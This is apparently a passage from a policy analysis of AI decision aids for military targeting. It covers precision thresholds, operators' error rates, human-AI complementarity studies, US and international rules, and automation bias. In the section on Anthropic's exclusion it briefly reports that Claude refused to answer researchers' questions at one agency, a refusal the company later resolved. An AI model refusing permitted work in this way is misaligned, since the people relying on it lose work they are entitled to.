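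Suppose the action is a strike, and the commander judges a wrong strike to be nine times as bad as a missed launcher. The bar is then 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. Since 85.5 true flags pass review, at most 9.5 of the 495 false flags can pass, a wrongful acceptance rate of about 1.9%. The operator's 10% rate is far above that limit, and showing that someone's rate is below 2% takes a long test.

If the action is to send a drone for another look, a missed launcher might instead be nine times as bad as a wasted flight. Sending the drone is then justified if at least 10% of the model's flags are correct. The flags meet that threshold without an operator's review, so the model is good enough for this operation even though it falls far short for the other one.

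Doctors use the same rule to decide when a test result justifies a procedure. Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg (2019), in *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis*, describe a doctor who would do no more than ten biopsies to find one dangerous prostate cancer. That doctor's bar is a 10% risk of such a cancer, and the doctor implicitly considers missing one nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. Commanders could likewise be asked the most flights they would make to find one launcher, which is easier to answer than how many times worse a missed launcher is than an unnecessary flight.

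Vickers and colleagues also use the bar to calculate a measure called net benefit. They multiply the number of false finds by the odds at the bar and subtract the result from the number of true finds. Each wasted drone flight therefore cancels a ninth of a launcher found, and each wrong strike cancels nine launchers hit. The table gives totals for the 10,000 vehicles, and doing nothing scores zero.

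| Who decides | Launchers acted on | Other vehicles acted on | Precision | Net benefit, drone | Net benefit, strike |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody reviews the flags | 90 | 495 | 15.4% | +35 | −4,365 |
| Operator, 40% wrongful acceptance | 85.5 | 198 | 30% | +63.5 | −1,696.5 |
| Operator, 10% | 85.5 | 49.5 | 63% | +80 | −360 |
| Operator, 1% | 85.5 | 5 | 95% | +85 | +41 |

For the drone, the raw flags are good enough, but reviewed flags are better. This simple form of net benefit doesn't show whether the review is worth doing, because it leaves out the time and effort of reviewing. The operator at 10% prevents about 445 wasted flights in 97.5 hours, or one for every 13 minutes of work. If drones are idle and analysts are scarce, the unit should fly on the raw flags without reviewing them.

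A single displayed probability may have to inform several actions with different thresholds. War on the Rocks' *59 Percent Likely Hostile*, written by a US Air Force pilot and a data engineer, describes a hypothetical soldier whose tablet reports three approaching men with a 59% chance of being hostile. The tablet lets him investigate further, pass the track to a remotely piloted aircraft, or coordinate a strike. The article warns that one soldier might read 59% as a coin toss and another as a near certainty. Under the thresholds used here, 59% is well above what he needs to investigate further and far below what he needs for a strike, so he can choose an action without first deciding whether the men are hostile.

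### Unknown base rates, unreliable scores and the law

The figure of 100 launchers is usually the least certain number in the calculation, because an army has to estimate how many its enemy has. If there were only 10 among the 10,000 vehicles, the raw flags would have a precision of 1.8%, and the operator at 10% would raise it to only about 15%.

Analysts could estimate the number of launchers from the number of flags, but a small error in the assumed false-flag rate can produce a large error in the estimate. If the rate were 5.5% in the field and the staff believed the tested figure of 5%, they would see about 635 flags and infer 158 launchers instead of 100. Thoroughly checking randomly chosen vehicles is slower but doesn't depend on the model's error rates.

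The base rate also changes as the operation proceeds. Suppose the army destroys half the launchers and films the remaining vehicles again. The model now produces 45 true flags and the same 495 false ones. Precision drops to 8.3%, below the threshold for sending a drone. After review by the operator who accepts 10% of false flags, it is 46% instead of 63%, even though the operator and the model perform as well as before. A unit that approved the procedure on the first day would need to redo the calculation.

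Applying the rule to average precision also treats every flag alike. Some flags are surely more reliable than others, and a unit could strike only on the most reliable ones if the model's confidence scores were true probabilities. Often they aren't, partly because of the base rate. Developers frequently train a model on a balanced set, half launchers and half other vehicles, because launchers are rare. Elkan gives the formula for correcting a score when the base rate changes, which amounts to multiplying the score's odds by the new base-rate odds and dividing by the old ones. A score of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. Moving from a base rate of one half to one of 1% divides those odds by 99, so a vehicle that the operator sees scored at 90% has odds of 1 to 11, or an 8.3% chance, of being a launcher.

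The correction covers only a change in the base rate, not other kinds of distribution shift, such as an enemy's use of camouflage nets.

Scores can be wrong as probabilities and still rank cases correctly. Vickers and colleagues imagine dividing every predicted risk by ten. The order of the patients stays the same, but a man with a 40% risk of cancer is told it is 4% and declines the biopsy. For a model that ranks well, Elkan recommends finding by experiment which score corresponds to the bar, instead of assuming the score is an accurate probability. Conversely, a model that gave every flag in the launcher example a score of 15.4% would be perfectly calibrated but no help in choosing between flags.

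Finally, the rule lets a large enough benefit outweigh any harm, which the law of armed conflict does not allow. Suppose a commander fears the missiles so much that they rate missing a launcher as nine times worse than hitting a civilian lorry. The threshold for a strike then falls to 10%, and the raw flags meet it, although about 85% of the vehicles struck would not be launchers. However large C2 is, the commander must still judge whether each strike is lawful, so a unit can use the calculation as a reason to refuse a strike but not as authority to carry one out.

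### Errors that the operator shares with the model

A wrongful acceptance rate has to be measured on the model's actual mistakes. An estimate based on how well analysts do on their own can be badly wrong, because the ordinary vehicles that the model wrongly flags are probably the ones that look most like launchers. The unaided analyst mentioned earlier mistook 1% of ordinary vehicles for launchers, or 99 out of 9,900. If all 99 were among the model's 495 false flags, the analyst's wrongful acceptance rate would be 20%, even with no tendency to follow the machine.

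The same problem affects second opinions. If two operators each let through 10% of false flags and their mistakes were independent, 1% would get past both, and precision would be 94%, enough for the strike. But suppose 5% of the false flags are decoys that fool anyone looking at that image, and the operators' other mistakes are independent. Each operator still lets through 10%, but about 26 false flags get past both, and precision is only 76%. A second sensor may expose the decoys.

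Showing people the model's answer can increase the overlap between their errors and the model's. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 416 paid online raters judged 3,957 items, including factual claims and records of AI systems behaving deceptively or unsafely. Three raters voted on each item. Without help, they were right on 36.7% of the items that Anthropic's Sonnet model got wrong. When they saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, they were right on 20.6%. With suggestions, they did better on the items Sonnet got right, so overall accuracy hardly changed (62.5% unaided, 61.7% with suggestions), and anyone who looked only at overall accuracy would have missed the drop. The comparison is observational, and online raters are not imagery analysts, but the drop was on the model's errors, which armed forces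 employ operators to catch.

The experiment also gives a reason to keep people involved. The humans shared fewer errors with a model than the two models, Sonnet and Google's Gemini, shared with each other. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the unaided committee would have been right 78% of the time, against 65.3% for Sonnet alone. But it is hard to know which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of task, confidence signal and pairing, and even the best selection rule for each was on average 0.3 percentage points less accurate than the better single source.

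*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) explains in theory how a machine's advice can make decisions worse. People tend to treat the advice as new evidence even if it rests on the same facts as their own opinion. For example, an analyst notices a long tube on a lorry, sees that the machine has flagged the lorry, and feels doubly sure, although the machine may have responded to the same tube. In the paper's mathematical model, advice helps if the person and the machine use mostly different information. If their information overlaps moderately, a weak aid makes decisions worse and only a strong one improves them. If it overlaps heavily, it is always best to rely on either the person alone or the machine alone. Because the model assumes an idealised decision-maker, it does not show how often advice does harm in practice.

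A rational operator would also have trouble if they didn't know how accurate the aid was. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, ask when such a person can be certain of gaining from a machine's forecast. Let γ be the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the machine's, δ the smallest plausible covariance between the machine's forecast and the truth, and n the share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise. In their basic model, a guaranteed gain is possible only if γ < δ × n. If the errors tend to go in opposite directions, γ is negative and any informative machine helps. If they tend to go the same way, the machine's forecasts have to track the truth more closely or the person's have to be noisier, so an expert with little noise gets no guarantee from a model that shares their mistakes.

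Byun and Wilder then measured the correlation between human errors and those of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. It was 0.96 on a set of general forecasting questions and 0.22 on forecasts of social science experiments. Combining human and model forecasts gave no improvement over well-calibrated human forecasts alone on the first set, and reduced the error by about 3% on the second. Telling the model to argue against the consensus lowered the correlation, but made it negative in only one case. These results are for forecasts, so they are weak evidence about vehicles in images, where human and model errors could be more or less correlated.

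### How human-machine pairs perform in experiments

The broadest evidence is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). Every experiment measured how people performed alone, how the AI performed alone and how the two performed together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons in total. The researchers combined these using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average results divided by the spread of the individual results. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

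People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Against the better of the two alone, g was −0.27 when people chose between fixed options, as an operator does with a flag, and +0.19 when they created something, such as a text. The positive result could be chance, since it comes from only 34 comparisons.

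Who was stronger to begin with made the largest difference. If the people were better than the AI, the pair beat both (+0.46). If the AI was better, the pair fell short of it (−0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks and shows the contrast well:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

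Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at knowing when to overrule the machine. A person made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems they examined, so this ability mattered a great deal. The explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it. If it is right, an operator who can't do a job unaided is probably a poor safeguard on software that does it well.

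An officer could reasonably object that the comparison with the AI alone is irrelevant to a strike, because the law requires a person to decide. The relevant figure is then the +0.64 gain over the unaided human. The researchers say that improving on the unaided human is a sensible aim where full automation is ruled out. The experiments also mostly scored accuracy, error or quality without weighting mistakes by their consequences in a war. In the launcher example, an operator who wrongly rejected 40 true flags while removing 40 false ones would leave the number of errors unchanged, but a commander who counts a wrong strike as nine times as bad as a missed launcher would strongly prefer that result.

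The averages also cover a very wide range of results, and many of the participants were online workers or students. The averages give a planner reason to doubt that a human check always helps, but the planner can't use them to predict how a particular analyst will do with a particular model.

Newer AI has not changed the pattern so far. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, looked only at generative AI, such as language models, in 420 almost entirely different papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (−0.35). The second figure comes from only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone, and it shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the data. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, and they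 call this a sanity check.

In the newer studies, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. This is a correlation, and the researchers made many such comparisons without correcting for their number, but it fits the launcher example, where the model searches 10,000 vehicles and the operator judges 585. The 2024 analysis had only three experiments that divided the task this way, too few to show whether it helps. In most of its decision experiments, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

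A unit that tests operators only with and without a decision aid will probably find that the aid helps, as most of these studies did. It should also score the model alone on the same images. If the model alone does better than the operators do with its help, the operators are rejecting too many correct flags or accepting too many wrong ones, and the unit can count each kind of error to find out which.

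## Uses that governments forbid, restrict or leave open

Governments have forbidden some uses of decision aids and attached conditions to others, so planners are not free to consider every use. These limits cover fewer uses than one might expect, and many of the rules are political statements or policies that a single official can cancel. The table lists the main rules, roughly from strictest to loosest.

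| Rule | Whom it binds | Who can waive or change it | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US commitments on nuclear launch | The US government | The president; Congress for the part in statute | Yes, as policy without penalties |
| US-China nuclear statement, 2024 | Nobody in law | Either government | A political statement only |
| US national security AI framework, 2024 | US agencies using AI in national security systems | Chief AI officers could waive safeguards but not prohibitions | Almost certainly not, since June 2026 |
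| Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | The Pentagon and US forces | The Deputy Secretary can waive the senior review | Apparently yes, with a revision ordered |
| Senate committee's fiscal 2027 rules | The Pentagon, if enacted | Congress | No final act by mid-November |
| Anthropic's terms of use | Anthropic's customers | Anthropic | Of little effect at the Pentagon, which has excluded the company |
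| UK directive JSP 936 | The Ministry of Defence | The ministry | Apparently yes |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Nobody in law | Each state for itself | A political commitment only |
| UN treaty on autonomous weapons | Nobody yet | The negotiating states | No |

### Nuclear launch decisions

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made a similar commitment with the United States that year. Congress then included a weaker statement in the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, that AI should not compromise the principle that people must take positive action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. The statement is law, but it creates no procedure or penalty.

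In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government defined "control" or offered a way to check the other's compliance. The statement gives diplomats on both sides agreed wording to build on, but a planner can't treat it as a rule.

The word "informing" in the American commitment matters a good deal for decision aids. Suppose software merges satellite and radar data and reports to the president that missiles are on the way. The president alone decides whether to launch, so a rule that covers only the launch decision would not apply to the software. A rule that covers informing the decision also requires a person somewhere in the warning process, though that person may have nothing to check the warning against.

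A Senate committee has proposed the narrower kind of rule, a categorical ban on using AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The committee's draft would still let the military use AI to choose nuclear targets, which a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit. A ban in law would be much firmer than a policy statement, but this one would not cover the software that warns the president of an attack.

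### The 2024 framework and its repeal

The most detailed American rules on use came in October 2024, in the Executive Office of the President's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) and the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, which implemented part of the memorandum. The framework bound the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other departments wherever AI formed part of a national security system, but it gave outsiders no right to sue.

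It prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose to do any of nine things:

- profile, target or track people solely because they exercise their constitutional or other legal rights
- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of ethnicity, sex, religion, disability and similar characteristics
- infer someone's emotional state from data about them, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff
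- infer religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
- estimate civilian casualties and other collateral damage before a strike, without rigorous testing and oversight by trained people responsible for the estimates
- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output, without warning the reader
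- remove the human from the loop in informing or executing a president's nuclear decision

The three prohibitions closest to military decision aids, on casualty estimates, intelligence reports and nuclear decisions, restrict how an agency uses AI in a sensitive task but don't ban AI from the task. An agency could use AI to estimate civilian casualties if it tested the system and had trained people oversee it, and it could circulate an intelligence report written entirely by AI if it labelled the report.

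The framework's next category after prohibited uses was "high-impact" uses, in which AI output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to matters such as national security, human rights or safety. It presumed that seven activities were high-impact, including using biometrics alone to track people in real time for military action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and using AI as the only means of producing finished intelligence. Others concerned immigration, hazardous chemical, biological and nuclear materials, and malicious software that rewrites itself. A separate category covered decisions about the government's own staff, such as promotions.

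Target nomination was not among the seven. An aid that identified a person as a threat would probably have qualified, because the classification could affect that person's safety. An aid that identified a vehicle would have qualified only under the general definition, and a unit could have argued that the aid's output was one input among several and so not a principal basis for the strike. The framework left autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's directive.

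For a high-impact use, an agency had to write down the purpose, expected benefit and risks, and show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It had to examine the data behind the model, or get a description from the supplier if it couldn't see the data, and test the system in realistic conditions. Where feasible, someone outside the development team also had to evaluate it. Agencies had to train operators, guard against automation bias, name the people accountable for decisions, give staff a way to report unsafe uses, and keep monitoring the system. If the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks, or the testing was inadequate, the agency was not allowed to use the system. These duties resemble the case-by-case criteria that researchers recommend to planners.

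The Executive Office of the President also let an agency's chief AI officer waive one or more safeguards for a particular application, for up to a year at a time, after consulting officials such as the agency's privacy officers. The officer could not waive the nine prohibitions. To grant a waiver, the officer had to find in writing that following the safeguard would increase the risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, cause exceptionally grave damage to national security, or create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". That last ground is broad, and in wartime almost any delay could meet it. But the officer could not delegate the power, had to notify the department head and the national security adviser within three days, and had to review every waiver annually. Departments also had to publish how many waivers they had granted.

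On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a replacement, National Security Presidential Memorandum 11. It rescinds the 2024 memorandum "and associated guidance", according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). The framework was guidance issued under that memorandum, so it was almost certainly rescinded too. Agencies had 180 days to start applying the safeguards, which were therefore compulsory for a little over 13 months.

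The new policy keeps some limits. Edwards lists a prohibition on using AI for censorship, ideological bias or unlawful surveillance, and a requirement that systems be reliable and controllable. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) also lists clear lines of accountability. These goals are much more general than a duty to test casualty estimates before a strike. The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) objects that the memorandum pays only lip service to civil liberties. That criticism would be unfair if the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies wrote rules as specific as the testing duty, and the memorandum does order them to update their policies. However, the prohibition on "unlawful" surveillance adds nothing to existing law.

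### Directive 3000.09 and the software that proposes targets

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in January 2023, sets design and approval rules for autonomous weapons, though it is often described as a ban. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, a phrase that the Arms Control Association notes has never had a clear definition. Autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary can waive that review for an urgent military need, but the weapon still needs a legal review. Some defensive systems, such as guns that protect a crewed ship from incoming missiles, don't need the senior review.

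Rosen and Anderson-Samways, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, object that the directive leaves out decision aids even though these already shape decisions to use lethal force. They suggest that officials have paid decision aids little attention because they presume that software which only recommends leaves human judgment intact. In practice, the software arranges the options before the human sees them, so an officer choosing among three strike plans does not consider a fourth that the software dropped.

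The directive also covers semi-autonomous weapons, which engage only targets that an operator has selected. These include weapons that identify possible targets and cue them to the operator. If the flagging software is part of a tank's fire-control computer, the directive's requirements for testing and human judgment apply to it. They don't apply if the same software runs in Maven and a headquarters passes the coordinates to an artillery battery, because the software is then not part of a weapon. The operator sees the same yellow box in both cases, and the operator in the headquarters probably affects many more strikes.

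Rosen and Anderson-Samways would update the directive to require four things:

- one named person in the chain of command who is accountable for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets
- careful human review of every such target at each stage of targeting
- logs and readable traces of the model's reasoning
- a legal review of the software as a means or method of warfare

Naming a person and keeping logs takes little effort and would make it possible to find out afterwards why a strike went wrong. The legal review would close the gap between the tank and the headquarters. Careful review at every stage is harder to enforce, because a unit can comply by having three people click "approve" on the same screen. Reasoning traces help only if they show how the model actually reached its output. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also suggest that the Pentagon demand such faithful traces from suppliers,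 but nobody yet knows how to guarantee them.

The June 2026 memorandum ordered the Pentagon to revise the directive, according to Rocco's *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*. In *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring said it expected the update soon and warned that the change could be radical. No public replacement appears to have followed, so the 2023 text presumably still applies. One difficulty is that people in the debate disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) proposes solving this by updating the existing definitions. For decision aids, changing the directive's scope would be more useful, but an order to speed up adoption makes that less likely.

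### The fiscal 2027 defence bills

Congress could settle the matter by statute, for which it usually uses the annual defence authorisation act. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the act on 10 June 2026. The draft includes rules on autonomous weapons and military AI, drawn mostly from a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted these rules into the base text. The Arms Control Association describes the draft as a mixture of restraint and encouragement, since it also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

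The draft would write the directive's review process into law and partly define "appropriate levels of human judgment". Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, intervene or shut it down, and switch to manual control. The system would have to give them adequate monitoring data and keep records of the data and logic behind each target selection. The Pentagon would also keep a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, as aviation authorities do for aircraft.

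Several of these provisions would be useful if they applied to decision aids. Records of target selection would let a unit measure how often its operators accept wrong nominations, and a battalion in one theatre could learn from a shared repository what had gone wrong in another. But manual control and fail-safe mechanisms are requirements for machines that act, and they would help less with decision aids, because an operator who can switch off a targeting aid at any moment can still approve 40% of its wrong nominations.

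The committee wants the Pentagon's operational test office to verify that systems work against an enemy who adapts. The Pentagon's budget request for the same year would cut that office's funding by two-thirds. If Congress passes the requirement and accepts the cut, the office will be able to do only limited testing.

The House passed its own version of the act on 22 July 2026, but the two chambers had not agreed on a single text when Congress returned after the November elections. Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026), dated 17 November, lists negotiating and passing the act as a remaining task, with disputes over total spending and Iran in the way. Democrats will control both chambers from January, and a bill that has not passed by then lapses, so Republicans have a reason to finish quickly. The Senate committee's AI rules are therefore still a proposal.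 The ban on nuclear launch by AI may have the best chance of surviving, since it has had support from both parties and does not prevent the Pentagon from doing anything it wants to do.

### Anthropic's two exclusions

A supplier can also restrict how its product is used through its terms of use. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for "all lawful uses". Anthropic objected to their use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Talks broke down in the winter of 2026. On 3 March Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which allows the Pentagon to bar contractors from using the company's products in their work for the department. The government normally reserves that label for firms tied to foreign adversaries.

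Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued in February that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a person choosing the targets. He also worried that AI surveillance could combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Much of that may be legal, because the law was written before it was easy to do, so terms allowing "all lawful uses" would not have ruled it out.

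The Pentagon argues that elected officials and the law should determine what the military does, and that a supplier's veto could get people killed during an operation. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research and engineering, repeated the point on television in November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms also exclude battlefield management and weapons development, which would make its models useless to most defence contractors.

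That is much broader than the two exclusions in MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. It is also hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude to support operations against Iran, which Freedom Bunker, citing CNBC, reports continued after the talks collapsed. Neither exclusion covers a system that proposes targets for a person to approve, so the supplier, like Directive 3000.09, permitted decision aids.

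The courts have split because the Pentagon used two statutes. In August a federal judge in California struck down the designation under one of them and found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority required only that Hegseth's judgement be reasonable. The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would violate its terms. The majority did not think the supplier needed a hostile motive, but the dissenting judge did.

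Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The court relied instead on Anthropic's role in training the model and its theoretical ability to send updates. By that reasoning, almost any language-model supplier could count as a risk if it disagreed with the department about how its model should be used.

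Seventeen former national security officials asked the court to reconsider. They argue that the Pentagon announced its conclusion before doing the required analysis, and that companies will stop building in safeguards if these can get them excluded. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later the full court had not decided whether to rehear the case, and the exclusion still stood. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expected the court to take the case because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

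The Pentagon is right that a unit relying on a model needs to know that it will respond. But an unexpected refusal and a published exclusion are different problems. A planner who knows months ahead that a model isn't available for a task can choose another, whereas a refusal during an operation leaves the staff with whatever they can still do by hand. The government's evidence included one example of each. A supplier's restrictions are a weak safeguard in any case, because they bind only its own customers, who can switch to another supplier. The June memorandum weakens them further by directing agencies to end agreements with companies whose "pattern of conduct" conflicts with the administration's policy, as Crowell points out.

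### Britain, the Political Declaration and the UN talks

The British directive JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which the Ministry of Defence wrote and can revise, has no list of forbidden uses like the American one. It covers AI of every kind, from weapons to office software, including targeting aids that are separate from the weapon. Each part of the ministry has a senior officer responsible for its AI, teams must assess the ethical and legal risks throughout a system's life, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. Separately, British policy rules out weapons that select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", a phrase about as open to interpretation as the American "appropriate levels of human judgment".

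The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023 and more than 50 states have endorsed, also expressly covers decision aids. These states commit to giving military AI well-defined uses, testing it, training the people who use it, and having senior officials oversee high-consequence applications. An early version also committed them to human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the final version left this out. The declaration is not legally binding. The American framework of 2024 gave it some force inside the US government by requiring military uses of AI to adhere to it, but that requirement presumably ended with the framework.

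The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where any state can block a decision. The negotiators' mandate asked them to draft elements of an agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. A new protocol would take effect only six months after 20 states had accepted it, so none can be in force in December 2026, whatever the conference decided. The talks do not cover decision aids, which fall under a newer General Assembly process on other military uses of AI. That process has so far produced resolutions and reports.

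The ICRC wants a treaty prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it proposes limits on the types of target, the area and duration of use, and the presence of civilians. It does not ask for a ban on decision aids, so a person using one must still judge whether an attack is lawful, as existing law requires. That duty is the firmest rule a planner faces, because the law of armed conflict applies everywhere and no chief AI officer can waive it. The law doesn't specify how many minutes a person needs to make that judgement, or how often that person may be wrong.

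### Whether categories do better than criteria

The seven questions for planners are an alternative to rules by category. The table applies both to the same uses, with the American rules as they stood before June 2026. Those rules don't fit every case neatly, so some entries are interpretations.

| Use | 2024 framework and Directive 3000.09 | Criteria applied to the operation |
|---|---|---|
| Flagging a vehicle for another drone flight | No restriction | Rely on it if enough flags are correct |
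| Flagging a vehicle for a strike | High-impact only if the flag is a principal basis | Use it as a lead to confirm |
| Classifying a person as a suspected terrorist | High-impact | Use it as a lead to confirm |
| Estimating civilian casualties before a strike | Prohibited without testing and trained oversight | Rely on it only if the operator can check the estimate |
| Forecasting that an enemy will attack | High-impact if AI alone produces the finished intelligence | Do not rely on the forecast |
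| Tracking people because of their political views | Prohibited | No clear answer |
| Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | A person must stay in the loop | Open to argument |

In the first five rows, the criteria work better than the categories. The criteria separate the drone flight from the strike by the consequences of an error, while the categories depend on words such as "principal basis" and "alone". A staff can satisfy those words by adding a person, which moves the use to a more lenient category, but the use is still dangerous if that person accepts 40% of the wrong flags. Categories also become outdated. Directive 3000.09 was written for weapons, and a headquarters platform with 100,000 users ended up outside it.

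The last two rows support forbidding uses by category. The criteria mostly concern errors, but tracking people for their opinions is worse when the software is accurate. Testing and operator training can't answer that objection, so somebody has to forbid the use outright. Anthropic excludes mass surveillance for the same reason. As Amodei explained it, the company excludes autonomous weapons because models aren't reliable enough, an argument that better models could overturn.

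The exception for cases where every alternative is worse lets a unit rely on an aid it cannot check. This is sensible for a ship's gun but a problem for nuclear launch. An official who believes that missiles will land in ten minutes could use the same reasoning to hand the launch decision to software, and that belief might itself come from a faulty warning. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missiles that did not exist. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm partly because a real attack would have involved far more than five. A rule made in advance means that officials do not have to decide in those ten minutes whether the exception applies.

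The unit that wants the aid usually answers the planner's questions, and it can persuade itself that the training data are close enough. An inspector can tell more easily whether a forbidden use took place than whether a judgement about data was reasonable. This is the best general argument for regulating uses by category, and it is especially strong for target nomination, where commanders are under pressure to produce targets.

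Governments can require target nomination to pass a strict test instead of banning it, and let the evidence decide whether a use goes ahead. The 2024 framework did this for high-impact uses, but it made the mistake of leaving nominations of objects to a general definition. A better rule would cover any software whose output can start a strike, whether or not it forms part of a weapon, and would require the unit to measure its operators' wrongful acceptance rate before relying on the software. Congress would have to write the rule into law for it to last longer than the framework did. Until then, control over target nomination depends mostly on the commander's own criteria and on how well the operators can catch errors.

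## How operators misjudge machine advice

An operator looking at Maven's screen can approve a yellow box that is wrong, overlook a vehicle that has no box, or reject a box that is right. The first two mistakes are the two forms of automation bias. The third may be algorithm aversion, or the operator may have checked the box fairly and misread the picture. An operator can easily eliminate any one of these mistakes by making more of another. For example, an operator who rejects every box will never approve a wrong one, but will also reject every correct one. Evidence about one kind of mistake therefore means little without evidence about the others.

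### Following wrong advice

Accepting a machine's recommendation takes much less effort than checking it. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for CSET, describes how people who trust an automated system too much watch both the system and the task less closely. For example, an analyst may start the week looking for a turret inside each box that the system labels as a tank and, a few hundred boxes later, treat the box itself as evidence of a tank.

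In severe cases, people stick to the machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. A faulty non-AI accounting system at the British Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters. The people in charge found it easier to believe that hundreds of sub-postmasters were stealing than that the software was faulty.

People who doubt their own ability are more likely to defer to a machine. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports an aircraft identification experiment in which participants who got every practice aircraft wrong changed more than 25% of their later answers after seeing an AI's advice, compared with about 18% for those with a perfect practice score. Deferring is sensible if the machine is better, but people can misjudge whether it is. The paper cites research in which people blamed themselves for mistakes the AI had caused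 and kept relying on it.

In a 2016 systematic review, Lyell and Coiera reported that people made significantly more automation bias errors with an aid whose accuracy was constantly high than with one whose accuracy varied between high and low. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, cite this review and infer that higher accuracy increases automation bias. The finding is slightly narrower because it compares steady accuracy with variable accuracy. Steadiness may matter as much as the level of accuracy, since people who have recently seen an aid fail have a reason to check it.

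Operators stop checking an aid that is rarely wrong because each check that finds nothing makes checking seem like a waste of time. Suppose, for example, that a check takes four minutes. If the aid is wrong once in five recommendations, the operator finds an error for every 20 minutes of checking. If it is wrong once in 100, finding an error takes 400 minutes, or most of a working day.

The more accurate aid can still be the better one, even if operators catch a smaller share of its errors. Suppose the weaker aid is wrong 20 times in 100 and operators accept 10% of its wrong recommendations, while the stronger aid is wrong once in 100 and they accept 80%. Then two errors in every 100 recommendations get past them with the weaker aid, but only 0.8 with the stronger one. If snow makes the stronger aid wrong 20 times in 100 and operators still accept 80% of its wrong recommendations, 16 errors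 in 100 get through, eight times as many as with the weaker aid, which they trusted less. Distribution shift is therefore especially dangerous in a system with a good record.

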